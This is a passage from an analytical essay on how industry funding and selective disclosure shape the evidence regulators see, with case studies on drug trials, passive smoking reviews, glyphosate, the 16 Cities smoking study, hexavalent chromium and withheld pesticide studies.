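OSHA also had a legal reason to forecast high costs. It had to convince a court that industry could afford the rule, and the safest way was to assume that companies would use proven equipment, even if something cheaper was likely to turn up. If the rule looked affordable on that assumption, lower costs would only strengthen the case. In the cotton dust analysis, OSHA's staff discussed the possibility that mills would modernise but left it out of the main cost estimate.

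Companies have an interest in forecasting high costs, since a high forecast may persuade the agency to weaken the rule. They also know their own plants best, but have little reason to look for a cheap solution while they are arguing that none exists. The plastics industry estimated what would happen if all the resin plants closed. That question suited the industry and was a misleading guide to the rule's effects, though the arithmetic may have been honest.

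Proving that a company deliberately inflated a forecast would require something like an internal estimate lower than the public one. The leaked Philip Morris documents that Evans-Reeves and colleagues describe do not provide that kind of evidence. They show a plan to spread the economic and smuggling arguments widely, partly through third parties, but a company might do the same if it believed its forecast.

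Wishful thinking can also make cost forecasts too low. In the mid-1960s, American forecasts for building nuclear power plants averaged $657 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2003 prices. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey report that the plants completed from 1983 onwards cost an average of $4,586, about seven times as much. Many people wanted to build these plants, whereas the PVC makers wanted to stop the rule whose cost they were estimating.

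## Whether the source of funding changes the findings

One misleading forecast, such as the plastics industry's in the vinyl chloride dispute, is weak evidence about industry research in general. Researchers therefore compare many studies to look for a *funding effect*, in which sponsored studies produce results or conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies of the same question do.

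The definition leaves the cause of the pattern open. A funding effect could result from fraud, careless research or *selective disclosure*, in which a company gives the agency its favourable studies and withholds the others. Hidden authorship could also contribute. Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a journal retracted a 25-year-old study of the weedkiller glyphosate because Monsanto had ghostwritten it. But a funding effect can arise even when every scientist is honest and every result is public. An agency would find that kind hardest to deal with, because it could inspect each study and find nothing wrong.

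### Drug and device trials

Medicine has the best data on the funding effect, because most trial reports name their funders and many trials address similar questions. The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000.

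Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked. The *risk ratio*, which is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, was 1.27, with a margin of error from 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

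The evidence on side effects is much weaker. Only four papers compared them, and the margin of error ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry studies could have been either more or less reassuring than the others. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, which covered 48 papers, had found industry studies less likely to report harms.

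Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the industry studies were worse by the usual risk-of-bias criteria. They found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on *blinding*, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. An official who graded the trials by these criteria would have rated the industry studies at least as highly as the others, and would still have formed a more favorable view of the products from them.

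Bero, who co-wrote the review and much of the research on tobacco submissions, told Medical Xpress (2017) that reviewers need tools that count a study's funding as a possible source of bias. Using such tools would go against the Society of Toxicology's principle of judging research on its merits alone.

The Cochrane team concluded that the gap reflects an industry bias that the standard checklists miss. Another possible explanation is that companies test drugs they expect to work. A large trial is expensive, and a company will usually pay for one only if earlier results look promising, whereas a university may try an old drug on a new disease even when success is unlikely. Company trials would then succeed more often without any bias, which could account for some or even most of the gap.

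The review also found that the conclusions of industry studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83, with a margin from 0.70 to 0.98). Picking promising drugs can produce good results, but it does not explain why conclusions would depart from those results. Only six papers had looked at this, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives newer figures for 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so neither percentage is typical of medicine as a whole. The comparison also leaves out trials without industry funding.

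Even a ratio of 1.27 matters because industry pays for most of the evidence. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, write that drug and device companies fund six times as many clinical trials as the U.S. federal government does.

### One hundred and six reviews of passive smoking

The largest funding effect on record comes from review articles, which summarise other people's research. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995, whose writers could all draw on much the same studies.

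Of the 106 reviews, 31 had an author with ties to the tobacco industry, and 29 of those concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful. Ten of the other 75 reviews reached the same conclusion.

After adjusting for article quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero calculated that tobacco ties multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by 88. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item in the British Medical Journal, misreported this as "88 times more likely", which is impossible because 88 times the 13% rate among other authors would exceed 100%. The rate among authors with tobacco ties was 94%, about seven times as high, which is still far above the ratio of 1.27 for drug trials.

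Very few of the reviewers had searched for studies systematically, which left them free to choose which studies to include and how much weight to give each one. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so a regulator who read them would seldom have known about the ties.

These figures do not show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. An official who judged the science by counting reviews would have been equally wrong either way.

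### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The following year the EPA proposed classifying it as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", and it has since kept that conclusion. Both agencies had considered tests for *genotoxicity*, or damage to a cell's genetic material, which can lead to cancer.

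*How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) lists the tests that each agency cited. According to EHN's *New analysis raises questions about EPA's classification on glyphosate weed killer*, Benbrook counted 36 positive tests among the EPA's 151 (24%) and 146 among IARC's 191 (76%). The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests by manufacturers, and IARC mostly on peer-reviewed articles. The table regroups the tests in the agencies' main tables by who ran them and what they measured.

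| Type of test | Manufacturers' tests that were positive | Published tests that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Mutations in mammals or their cells | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Broken or rearranged chromosomes | 0 of 9 | 13 of 18 |
| Micronuclei (stray pieces of chromosome outside a cell's nucleus) | 1 of 29 | 14 of 26 |
| Direct DNA damage, such as broken strands | 0 of 2 | 59 of 68 |
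| All tests | 1 of 95 (1%) | 89 of 122 (73%) |

The bottom row exaggerates the disagreement, because the two groups mostly ran different tests. More than half of the manufacturers' tests looked for mutations in bacteria, which hardly anyone found, while more than half of the published tests looked for direct DNA damage, which nearly everyone found. But even without those two rows, one of the manufacturers' 42 tests was positive, compared with 29 of the 47 published tests.

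The gap also depends on what the laboratories tested. Roundup and similar products contain ingredients besides glyphosate, including surfactants that help it get into the plant. When glyphosate alone was tested for micronuclei in live mammals, one of the manufacturers' 14 tests was positive, compared with two of six in the published studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the finished products, none of the manufacturers' 15 tests was positive, compared with seven of 13 in the published studies, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

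The EPA gave the finished products little weight because it was assessing *risk*, meaning whether glyphosate was likely to cause cancer at the doses people ordinarily receive, mainly in food. IARC assesses *hazard*, meaning whether something can cause cancer under some circumstances, even if the danger is very small at current exposures. IARC also gave weight to studies of people who had been near heavy spraying.

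Benbrook criticises the EPA, but he thinks IARC would probably not have chosen its "probably carcinogenic" category if it had limited its assessment as the EPA did. The two verdicts are therefore partly compatible, and the source of funding cannot explain all of the difference between them. Genotoxicity was only part of IARC's case, which also included tumours in animals and limited evidence of lymphoma in people.

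### The EPA's answer, and Bayer's

In a 2018 memorandum, *Glyphosate*, the EPA defended its use of company data. Perron and Bloem (2018) pointed out that manufacturers must submit guideline studies, and that EPA scientists write their own evaluation of each one from a report that often runs to well over a thousand pages. They also thought IARC's evidence was incomplete, because IARC had considered eight animal cancer studies and the EPA had used 15. IARC had also counted genetic tests on worms, fish, reptiles and plants, which the EPA considered irrelevant to people.

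IARC left out some of the industry's animal studies. Its explanation, quoted by the campaign group Center for Food Safety (2022), was that the published summary lacked details such as survival data and statistical methods. The EPA favoured tests with full records and a standard design, most of which came from companies, while IARC required enough published detail for outsiders to judge, which favoured academic work. Both rules are respectable and neither is based on funding, but they largely sort studies by funder.

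A second memorandum, Perron (2020), in *Glyphosate*, directly addressed Benbrook's paper. His tables had led the EPA to re-examine one study it had earlier dismissed as irrelevant. Perron accepted that the study was relevant, but in it glyphosate alone had only a hormonal effect, which did not increase with the dose. She also reviewed dozens of newer articles and found recurring faults. Many researchers had not measured how much glyphosate the animals received or had used a product with unknown ingredients. Some had tested only one dose, and others had injected the chemical or given it through the nose.

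These are good reasons to doubt what such studies show about pure glyphosate. Unknown ingredients are a less convincing reason to exclude the products, because people spray the products rather than pure glyphosate.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, cites the number of regulators that agree with the EPA. Its *EPA and Other Regulators' Assessments of IARC* quotes a list that includes authorities in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and the European Union. Agreement among so many regulators matters, but Benbrook points out that they mostly read the same manufacturers' studies, so their conclusions are not independent tests.

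Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objects to hazard assessment itself, arguing that IARC counts any evidence of cancer, however hard to interpret or remote from real exposure. Kabat is right to warn against treating IARC's verdict as an estimate of anyone's risk from eating breakfast cereal, but the objection is weaker for someone who sprays Roundup all day from a leaking backpack sprayer.

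The EPA will soon have to address that person's risk too. Benbrook, Mesnage and Sawyer (2023) note that a federal appeals court threw out the agency's human health assessment in 2022. The EPA expects to publish a new assessment by the end of 2026, and National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) reports that it will cover finished products and exposure at work.

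### Negative results that nobody publishes

Academic science has its own bias, which could explain some of the gap. Journal editors are likely to find DNA damage more interesting than its absence, and a scientist whose test found no damage may not bother to write it up.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Benbrook counted a test as positive if it had at least one statistically significant response at any dose. If a laboratory tests a harmless chemical at four doses, using the conventional 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. At that rate, 480 such tests would yield about 89 false alarms, the same as the number of positive tests in the published literature. To produce that literature, scientists would have published all 89 positive tests and only 33 of the 391 negative ones.

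That would mean about 360 negative tests went unpublished, which seems too many for this to be the full explanation. A weaker version of the explanation is quite believable. Of 27 further studies that appeared after the agencies' reviews, 26 reported a positive result. Even for a chemical that does damage DNA, 96% is suspiciously high, since small studies often miss real effects.

The same calculation is awkward for the manufacturers. Laboratories tend to use stricter rules for calling a bacterial test positive, so leaving those tests out is fairer. If the companies had read the remaining 44 tests by Benbrook's rule, they should still have found about eight false positives, but they reported one.

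Part of the reason may be how the companies classify results. According to Benbrook, they sometimes report a genotoxic response but label the test negative, arguing that the dose was excessive, the chemical was killing the cells in some other way, or people would not be exposed by that route. Each of these reasons can be sound. Dying cells, for example, often have broken DNA. But Benbrook could not establish how regulators decide whether to accept such reasons, or how many tests either side had run and not disclosed.

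### Choices made before the experiment

A sponsor can influence a finding without altering the data, most easily by choosing the question. All of the manufacturers' long-term animal studies tested glyphosate without the other ingredients in herbicide products. The EPA regarded the data as essentially complete under its testing requirements, so the companies were not evading a rule.

The omission may matter. In one test on human liver cells that Benbrook cites, killing half the cells took 19,323 parts per million of glyphosate alone but only 62 parts per million of a commercial product. But the product's surfactants act like detergents and readily kill cells in a dish, so the test is poor evidence that swallowing traces of the product is dangerous.

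Sponsors can also choose the dose and the comparator. A company that wants its cholesterol drug to look good can compare a high dose of it with a low dose of a rival. The trial may be large, blinded and properly randomised, and its result may be true, but it will not show which drug is better at equivalent doses. In toxicology, sponsors may be tempted to use a dose too low or a group of animals too small to show harm. Academics can make the opposite mistake and use amounts or routes of exposure that no human will ever encounter.

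The choice of endpoint can also favor a sponsor. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, with one another or with other drugs. All but three reported only *surrogate* outcomes, measurements such as cholesterol levels that stand in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks. Surrogates help a sponsor whose drug improves the measurement more than it helps the patient, but they also make trials quicker and cheaper for everyone, so their use does not prove bias.

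The many bacterial tests of glyphosate raise a similar suspicion. The EPA requires one such test for an active ingredient. Manufacturers supplied 51 on glyphosate and its products, continuing long after it was clear that the result would be negative. Benbrook sees little scientific value in the repetition beyond a longer list of reassuring results. He also mentions less sinister reasons, namely that the tests are cheap and that several companies needed data for their own brands.

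Finally, whoever writes up a trial chooses how to describe the result. The report of a trial that found no overall benefit may still end with a sentence about promising signs in some patients, and readers often cannot tell who wrote that sentence. Of the 95 statin trials that declared industry funding, only 20 described what the sponsor had done. Devji and Busse add that sponsors commonly have publication agreements that limit academic authors' independence.

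### Funding honest scientists

In all of these cases, somebody makes a choice that suits the sponsor. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by industrial selection* that a company can bias a whole field even if no scientist makes such a choice, as long as scientists already disagree about methods and the career system rewards productivity.

Suppose 100 scientists each run one study of a drug a year. Half of them use a method that favours the drug 70% of the time, and the other half use one that favours it 30% of the time. Together they produce 50 favourable studies out of 100. The manufacturer then pays each scientist in the first half to run two extra studies a year. That half now produces 150 studies, of which 105 are favourable, while the other half still produces 50, of which 15 are. The share of favourable studies has risen from 50% to 60%, although no scientist has changed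 methods or distorted a result.

Hiring makes the shift larger. If universities hire in proportion to what each method's users have published, three-quarters of the next generation will use the first method. If the company keeps paying for their extra studies, 66% of the literature will favour the drug, even though most of these scientists could truthfully say that the money had never influenced them.

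Holman and Bruner support their model with the case of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors used to give these drugs to some heart-attack survivors, on the theory that this would prevent sudden death. Researchers who measured heartbeats got favourable results and attracted company money. But a large government-funded trial that measured deaths instead found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

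The argument shows what can happen, but not how often it does. If it is right, though, comparisons like Cochrane's may understate the problem. Once the favoured method becomes standard, independent scientists will use it too, and the gap between industry-funded and independent studies will shrink while the literature as a whole becomes more biased. Disclosure would not help much, because the scientists have no wrongdoing to disclose. Even independent grants could worsen the bias if the funder chose scientists by their publication records, which company money had helped to build. The same conditions exist in other fields where companies pay for much of the research, including artificial intelligence.

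### The critics' own interests

Benbrook had a stake in the glyphosate dispute. From 2016 he was an expert witness for people suing Monsanto because they believed its weedkillers had given them lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He disclosed this in the paper and stated that the lawyers had no part in the work. A charitable trust paid for it through a children's health group, and his earlier funders included both organic food companies and pesticide manufacturers. Monsanto asked a court to exclude his testimony because he had no training in toxicology.

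A definition of independence that considers only money from regulated companies would miss most of this. The sums at stake in litigation are large. EHN reports that the first plaintiff to go to trial won $289 million, which the judge cut to $78 million. A researcher at US Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, wrote the EHN article. If a payment from Monsanto is a reason to check a study carefully, so is a payment from the lawyers suing the company.

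Benbrook's counts hold up fairly well under that kind of check. He took the "positive" and "negative" labels from the agencies' tables, ten reviewers read the paper before publication, and Bayer can recount the tests. His explanation of the counts deserves more caution, especially his suggestion that unpublished negative results matter little on the industry side, which he could not verify.

The incentive from lawsuits may now weaken. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that users cannot sue Bayer under state law for leaving a cancer warning off the label. But scientists with no financial interest also want their hypotheses to succeed, and they face many of the same choices as a company.

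In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined several studies of glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. They expected the danger to be greatest at the highest exposures, so they used the results for the most exposed people. This is a sensible way to look for a real effect, but it is also the choice most likely to produce a high estimate. Perron reports that the EPA disagreed with how they had included a large study of American farmers, and that the agency's recalculation put the risk at 1.14 times normal, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.50. Before that study's latest results came out, the EPA had estimated the risk at 1.27 times normal, with a margin from 1.01 to 1.59, which was barely statistically significant.

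## Withheld studies and hidden sponsors

The EPA could recalculate the lymphoma risk because it had the studies behind the estimate. But selective disclosure can mislead the agency even when every study it receives is accurate, because it cannot recheck studies it has never received.

### Six studies out of twenty

Suppose a test finds "no effect" 30% of the time if a product is harmful and 90% of the time if it is safe. A company runs the test 20 times, submits only the six results that show no effect, and withholds the 14 that show one.

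A safe product is three times as likely as a harmful one to produce a "no effect" result (0.9 / 0.3). A regulator who started with even odds and took the six "no effect" results at face value would put the odds that the product is safe at 729 to 1 (3⁶). But a harmful product is seven times as likely as a safe one to produce a result that finds an effect (0.7 / 0.1). Fourteen such results multiply the odds of harm by about 678 billion (7¹⁴). Combining all twenty results gives odds of about 930 million to 1 that the product is harmful (678 billion / 729).

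The real odds would be less extreme because studies from one company tend to share laboratories and design flaws, but the regulator would still be badly misled.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) explains when withholding results should fail. If a regulator knows that a company ran 20 tests but sees only 19 results, it can infer that the missing one was unfavourable, because the company would have shown all 20 if they were favourable. The same reasoning applies if the company shows 18 results, 17 or fewer, so it gains nothing by withholding any.

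A regulator can judge a product from a company's reassuring test results only if it knows how many tests the company ran. A harmful product tested 20 times will produce six reassuring results on average, and a safe product will produce six after about seven tests. A regulator who sees six reassuring results, and cannot find out whether the company ran seven tests or 20, learns very little. An honest company suffers too, because it cannot prove that it has withheld nothing. Readers of an AI developer's selected safety tests have the same difficulty.

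Milgrom and Roberts also showed that rivalry can protect even a naive decision-maker, because a party with the opposite interest and the same information will supply whatever its rival leaves out. In rulemaking, a union or health charity has the motive to do this but can rarely see a company's files.

Selective reporting can mislead policymakers even when no results are hidden. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2020) simulates scientists who test two options, one slightly better than the other, and share all their results. A propagandist passes on to policymakers only the results that favour the worse option. The policymakers, who treat the propagandist as an ordinary source, can become confident that the worse option is better even as the scientists settle on the right answer.

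Selective citation is easier when studies are small, because more of them favor the worse option by chance. If the better option succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten trials each will show it succeeding less than half the time. With 100 trials each, about 13% will, and with 1,000 trials, fewer than one in 1,000. A policymaker who relied on a lobbyist's reading list might be misled, even though reading all the studies would prevent this.

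### The 16 Cities study

In 1994 OSHA proposed an indoor air rule that would have restricted smoking at work. Much of the evidence on lung cancer came from non-smokers married to smokers, and OSHA assumed that exposure at work was at least as high as at home. A consultant had advised OSHA in 1988 to check this by having people wear air monitors, but OSHA had not done so.

*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which draws on about 500 internal and court documents, describes how a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds proposed a national survey in 1992 for use against OSHA's expected rule. The Center for Indoor Air Research, a tobacco industry body, approved $1.2 million for 12 cities and later another $440,000 for four more. Roger Jenkins of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory, presented the work as its co-leader, but Reynolds scientists had designed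 the study, and the company's staff ran the fieldwork and analysed the samples.

The 1,564 participants, all non-smokers, wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day. The study concluded that exposure in homes with smoking was two to four times as high as in workplaces that allowed it.

That conclusion depended on what counted as a smoking workplace. The category included offices that confined smoking to designated areas, and some where the participant saw nobody smoke all day. Restricted workplaces made up more than half of the category, although the critics give 53% in one passage and over 68% in another. The median nicotine level in unrestricted workplaces was 6.5 times that in restricted ones. Only about 10% of the participants worked somewhere with no restrictions.

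Jenkins presented the results at OSHA's hearing in January 1995, where Matt Myers questioned him on behalf of health organisations. Jenkins agreed that the number of cigarettes smoked nearby affects exposure, as he had written in a book. The participants had recorded that number hourly in diaries, so Myers asked why the submission left it out. Jenkins said the diaries were self-reported and he doubted their value. In 1999 he co-wrote a paper that used the diaries and found that the number of cigarettes did affect exposure.

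The re-analysis examined how much smoke people would avoid if their workplaces were smoke-free, which was a more useful question for OSHA. It used the study's own tables to compare people with similar homes. Working around smoking roughly doubled total 24-hour exposure for people who lived with smokers and raised it more than tenfold for those with smoke-free homes. The original finding that people got more smoke at home could still be true, partly because they spent 16 hours a day away from work and eight at work, but it gave OSHA little reason to leave workplace smoking unregulated.

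Jenkins showed some independence from the funder. In 1993 he complained to it that too few participants both lived and worked with smokers, which led to the four extra cities. In 1997 he described Reynolds's role in full during a lawsuit by flight attendants. The judge then barred him from testifying about the study because the company's involvement raised doubts about the study's reliability. The published paper had thanked the Reynolds scientists without listing them as co-authors. A Reynolds manager wrote in an internal memo that they were not listed "because of the political beliefs of some sponsors".

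The critics had also taken part in the dispute. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* discloses that Katharine Hammond had reviewed Jenkins's documents for OSHA and that Stanton Glantz had testified for the agency. However, their comparison is easy to check because it uses published figures. OSHA withdrew its proposal in 2001, but it is unclear how much the 16 Cities Study contributed to that decision, since the study was only one part of the industry's campaign.

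### The chromium report

The 16 Cities data reached OSHA in a misleading form. In a dispute over hexavalent chromium, a metal compound used in chrome plating, alloys and pigments, the industry had a relevant report but did not send it to the agency.

Hexavalent chromium causes lung cancer. OSHA's limit of 52 micrograms per cubic metre came from a 1943 recommendation meant to stop the compound from making holes in workers' noses. A union and the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for a limit of 0.25 in 1993, and a court eventually ordered OSHA to issue a new rule. In October 2004 the agency proposed a limit of 1. Industry representatives objected that the evidence came from workers whose exposures were much higher than today's. OSHA had already asked for data on workers with low exposures.

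*Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) found that the industry had commissioned such a study, covering two American and two German plants. The consultants delivered their final report in September 2002 and later published the study as two papers, one for each country. The table compares the odds of dying from lung cancer in the full report with those in the German paper. Margins of error are in brackets.

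| Average exposure (micrograms per cubic metre) | Four-plant report, 2002 | German paper, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| 1.2 to 5.8 | 4.9 times as high (1.5–16.0) | Included in the comparison group |
| 5.8 or more | 20.2 times as high (6.2–65.4) | 6.9 times as high (2.6–18.2) |

The German paper merged the low and middle groups, so readers could no longer see the higher risk in the middle group, whose exposures began just above OSHA's proposed limit. It reached OSHA in October 2005, months after the agency closed the record.

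The American paper appeared in a journal a few weeks before the record closed. It reported no increase in lung cancer, but its data included only three lung cancer deaths. That count is consistent with a true long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 deaths, so the paper could not rule out a large increase. A steel industry association nevertheless warned OSHA that ignoring the study would be "arbitrary and capricious", a legal phrase that signals a possible lawsuit. A plastics association wrote that the German plants had shown extra deaths only in the highest exposure group. OSHA could not check this claim because it did not have the German data.

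Michaels and colleagues learned of the full report through the bankruptcy of the foundation that had managed the study. They gave the report to OSHA in June 2005.

According to Michaels and colleagues, the consultants replied to their critics in the journal that another journal had rejected the German part, and that exposure had been measured with air samples in America but urine samples in Germany. The difference in measurement is a problem. But the consultants had stressed the need to pool the plants in their proposal, and they did pool them in their final report. The other journal's rejection also does not explain why nobody sent the report to OSHA when the agency asked for such data.

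The full report was less conclusive than the table suggests. Across the four plants, workers died of lung cancer 1.66 times as often as expected (1.08 to 2.46) when the researchers used national death rates for the German workers. With German regional rates, the figure fell to 1.37 (0.89 to 2.03), an excess that could be due to chance. Lurie also had a stake in the dispute because he worked for Public Citizen, which had sued to force OSHA to act.

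In February 2006 OSHA set the limit at 5, five times its original proposal. The agency already had the full report and based the higher limit mainly on what companies could achieve and afford, so the industry's silence probably did not decide the outcome. Still, the new limit allowed most of the exposures in the middle group (1.2 to 5.8), where the report had found higher odds of lung cancer.

The two sides had unequal access to each other's data. Exponent, a consulting firm working for the industry, used freedom-of-information law to obtain the raw data from an EPA-funded study of Baltimore chromium workers, then wrote a critique for use against the proposed rule. The industry's own data were private. The industry also paid its consultants through its trade association's lawyers so it could claim legal privilege over their work.

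### Nine pesticide studies missing in Europe

These two cases came to light through lawsuits and a bankruptcy, so it is hard to judge how common such conduct is. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) counted undisclosed studies by checking whether studies that companies had given to the EPA were also in the files that companies submitted to the European Union.

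Mie and Rudén looked at tests of harm to the developing brain, in which a laboratory gives rats a pesticide during pregnancy and nursing, then examines their offspring's brains and behaviour. The EU does not always require such a test, but its rules have long required companies to report the studies they have done or justify leaving them out. Of 35 studies submitted in the United States, nine (26%) were missing from the latest European files, and Mie and Rudén found no justification for any of the omissions.

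Some of the missing studies affected regulation. Syngenta sponsored a study of the insecticide abamectin in 2005 and repeated it in 2007, but neither version was in the file that five other companies submitted in 2016. Austrian regulators asked Syngenta for the studies, and the EU then lowered the doses it considers safe and moved to restrict some uses, such as on apples. The EU renewed abamectin's approval on the new terms in 2023.

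Mie and Rudén conclude that three of the nine studies had already affected European decisions and that four more might. One had no effect, and they knew too little about the last to judge.

That does not prove that companies held back the studies because of their results. Mie and Rudén did not compare the results of the nine missing studies with those of the 26 that companies disclosed. The missing study on the pesticide fenamiphos was fairly reassuring, yet AMVAC, the company seeking renewal, had asked regulators to waive the test without mentioning that a study existed. Mie and Rudén believe Bayer sponsored the study, and AMVAC may not have known about it.

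"Missing" is also too strong a word for the ethoprophos study, another of the nine, because European regulators had evaluated it in 2005. They saw no behavioural effect, while the EPA found changes at every dose. The 2016 renewal file contained neither the study nor the EPA's finding.

Bayer and Syngenta had each sponsored three of the studies, and *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (2023) reports that both rejected the conclusions. Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* maintains that the company supplied everything the rules required at the time and that the studies would not have changed the assessments. The second claim is plausible for fenamiphos but hard to reconcile with ethoprophos, because the behavioural effects contributed to the EU's refusal to renew that pesticide's approval in 2019.

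According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, the Japanese company ISK said it had submitted its 2005 study in 2020 and had not been obliged to do so earlier. Nissan Chemical submitted a 2007 study in February 2023.

In their replies, the companies assume that a sponsor can judge whether its own study matters. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's interpretation with the regulators' in six cases. In four, regulators found harm at a lower dose than the laboratory had. In a fifth, regulators agreed with the laboratory on the dose but identified a more serious effect.

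Companies applying to renew glyphosate's approval in Europe also left out a relevant study. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) describes this 2001 test of one form of the weedkiller, glyphosate-trimesium, in which the offspring of treated rats moved about differently from those of untreated rats. Nobody sells that form any more, so the test may have little bearing on current products, but the application contained no study of this kind that followed official test guidelines.

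### The glyphosate review that Monsanto helped write

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that concluded Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that in 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having the company write it. Outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

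The journal did nothing for eight years. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said that nobody had complained to him directly until Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes did so in July 2025. He retracted the review that November, citing the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers. He also objected that its conclusions on cancer rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. Nestle (2026) lists possible undisclosed payments to the authors among his other concerns.

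Bayer replied that the review's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their support. That is true, but a reader would not take thanks for "scientific support" to mean that the company had written part of the text. Williams's college looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

The editorial *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), which has 66 signatories, calls for the retraction to be reversed. It points out that the editor identified no scientific error. It also says that the omitted studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not share them, and that the review disclosed this. If so, the omission is much less suspicious than it first appears.

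The editorial adds that later assessments, which included those studies, reached the same conclusion. The assessments by government agencies carry more weight than two of the others it cites, a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial, and a 2016 paper led by Williams himself. Retraction Watch reports that three glyphosate papers with Williams as an author needed corrections in 2018 because they had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

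Ten of the 66 signatories disclosed work or legal testimony connected with glyphosate. Others worked for firms such as Dow and Exponent, which have a wider interest in how journals treat company research. Borgert and colleagues object in turn that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, and they link the fund to litigation campaigns against industry.

Kaurov and Oreskes found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate, and that policy documents and Wikipedia continued to cite it after the email became public. It probably had less direct influence on regulators than its citation record suggests. According to Borgert and colleagues, EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. Agencies like EFSA work mainly from the original studies. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto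 Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes a similar assurance from the EPA about its coming assessment.

Legislators and journalists are unlikely to read thousand-page laboratory reports, so they rely on reviews to summarise them. The hidden authorship matters more for these readers, because Monsanto's summary of its own studies looked like an outside check on them. More retractions may follow. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that both papers' authors deny that anyone ghostwrote them.

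### Charities that comment after a gift

Companies can also gain apparently independent support by giving money to non-profits. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched grants from corporate foundations with comments on American federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did.

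The researchers also found that agencies' discussion of the comments in their final rules was closer to the company's own comment when groups that had recently received its money had commented too. An agency that hears the same point from a manufacturer and a charity may reasonably take it more seriously, but it may not know that the manufacturer gave the charity money.

This doesn't prove that the companies bought opinions. A company may give to groups that already agree with it, and a grant may let a small charity voice a view it has held for years. The timing makes long-standing agreement a less convincing explanation, though a group that has just become active on an issue might both attract a grant and have reason to comment. Even when a charity is entirely sincere, the company's funding weakens the protection that Milgrom and Roberts expected from rivalry, because the company has helped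 decide which sincere groups the agency hears from.

### Which remedies work

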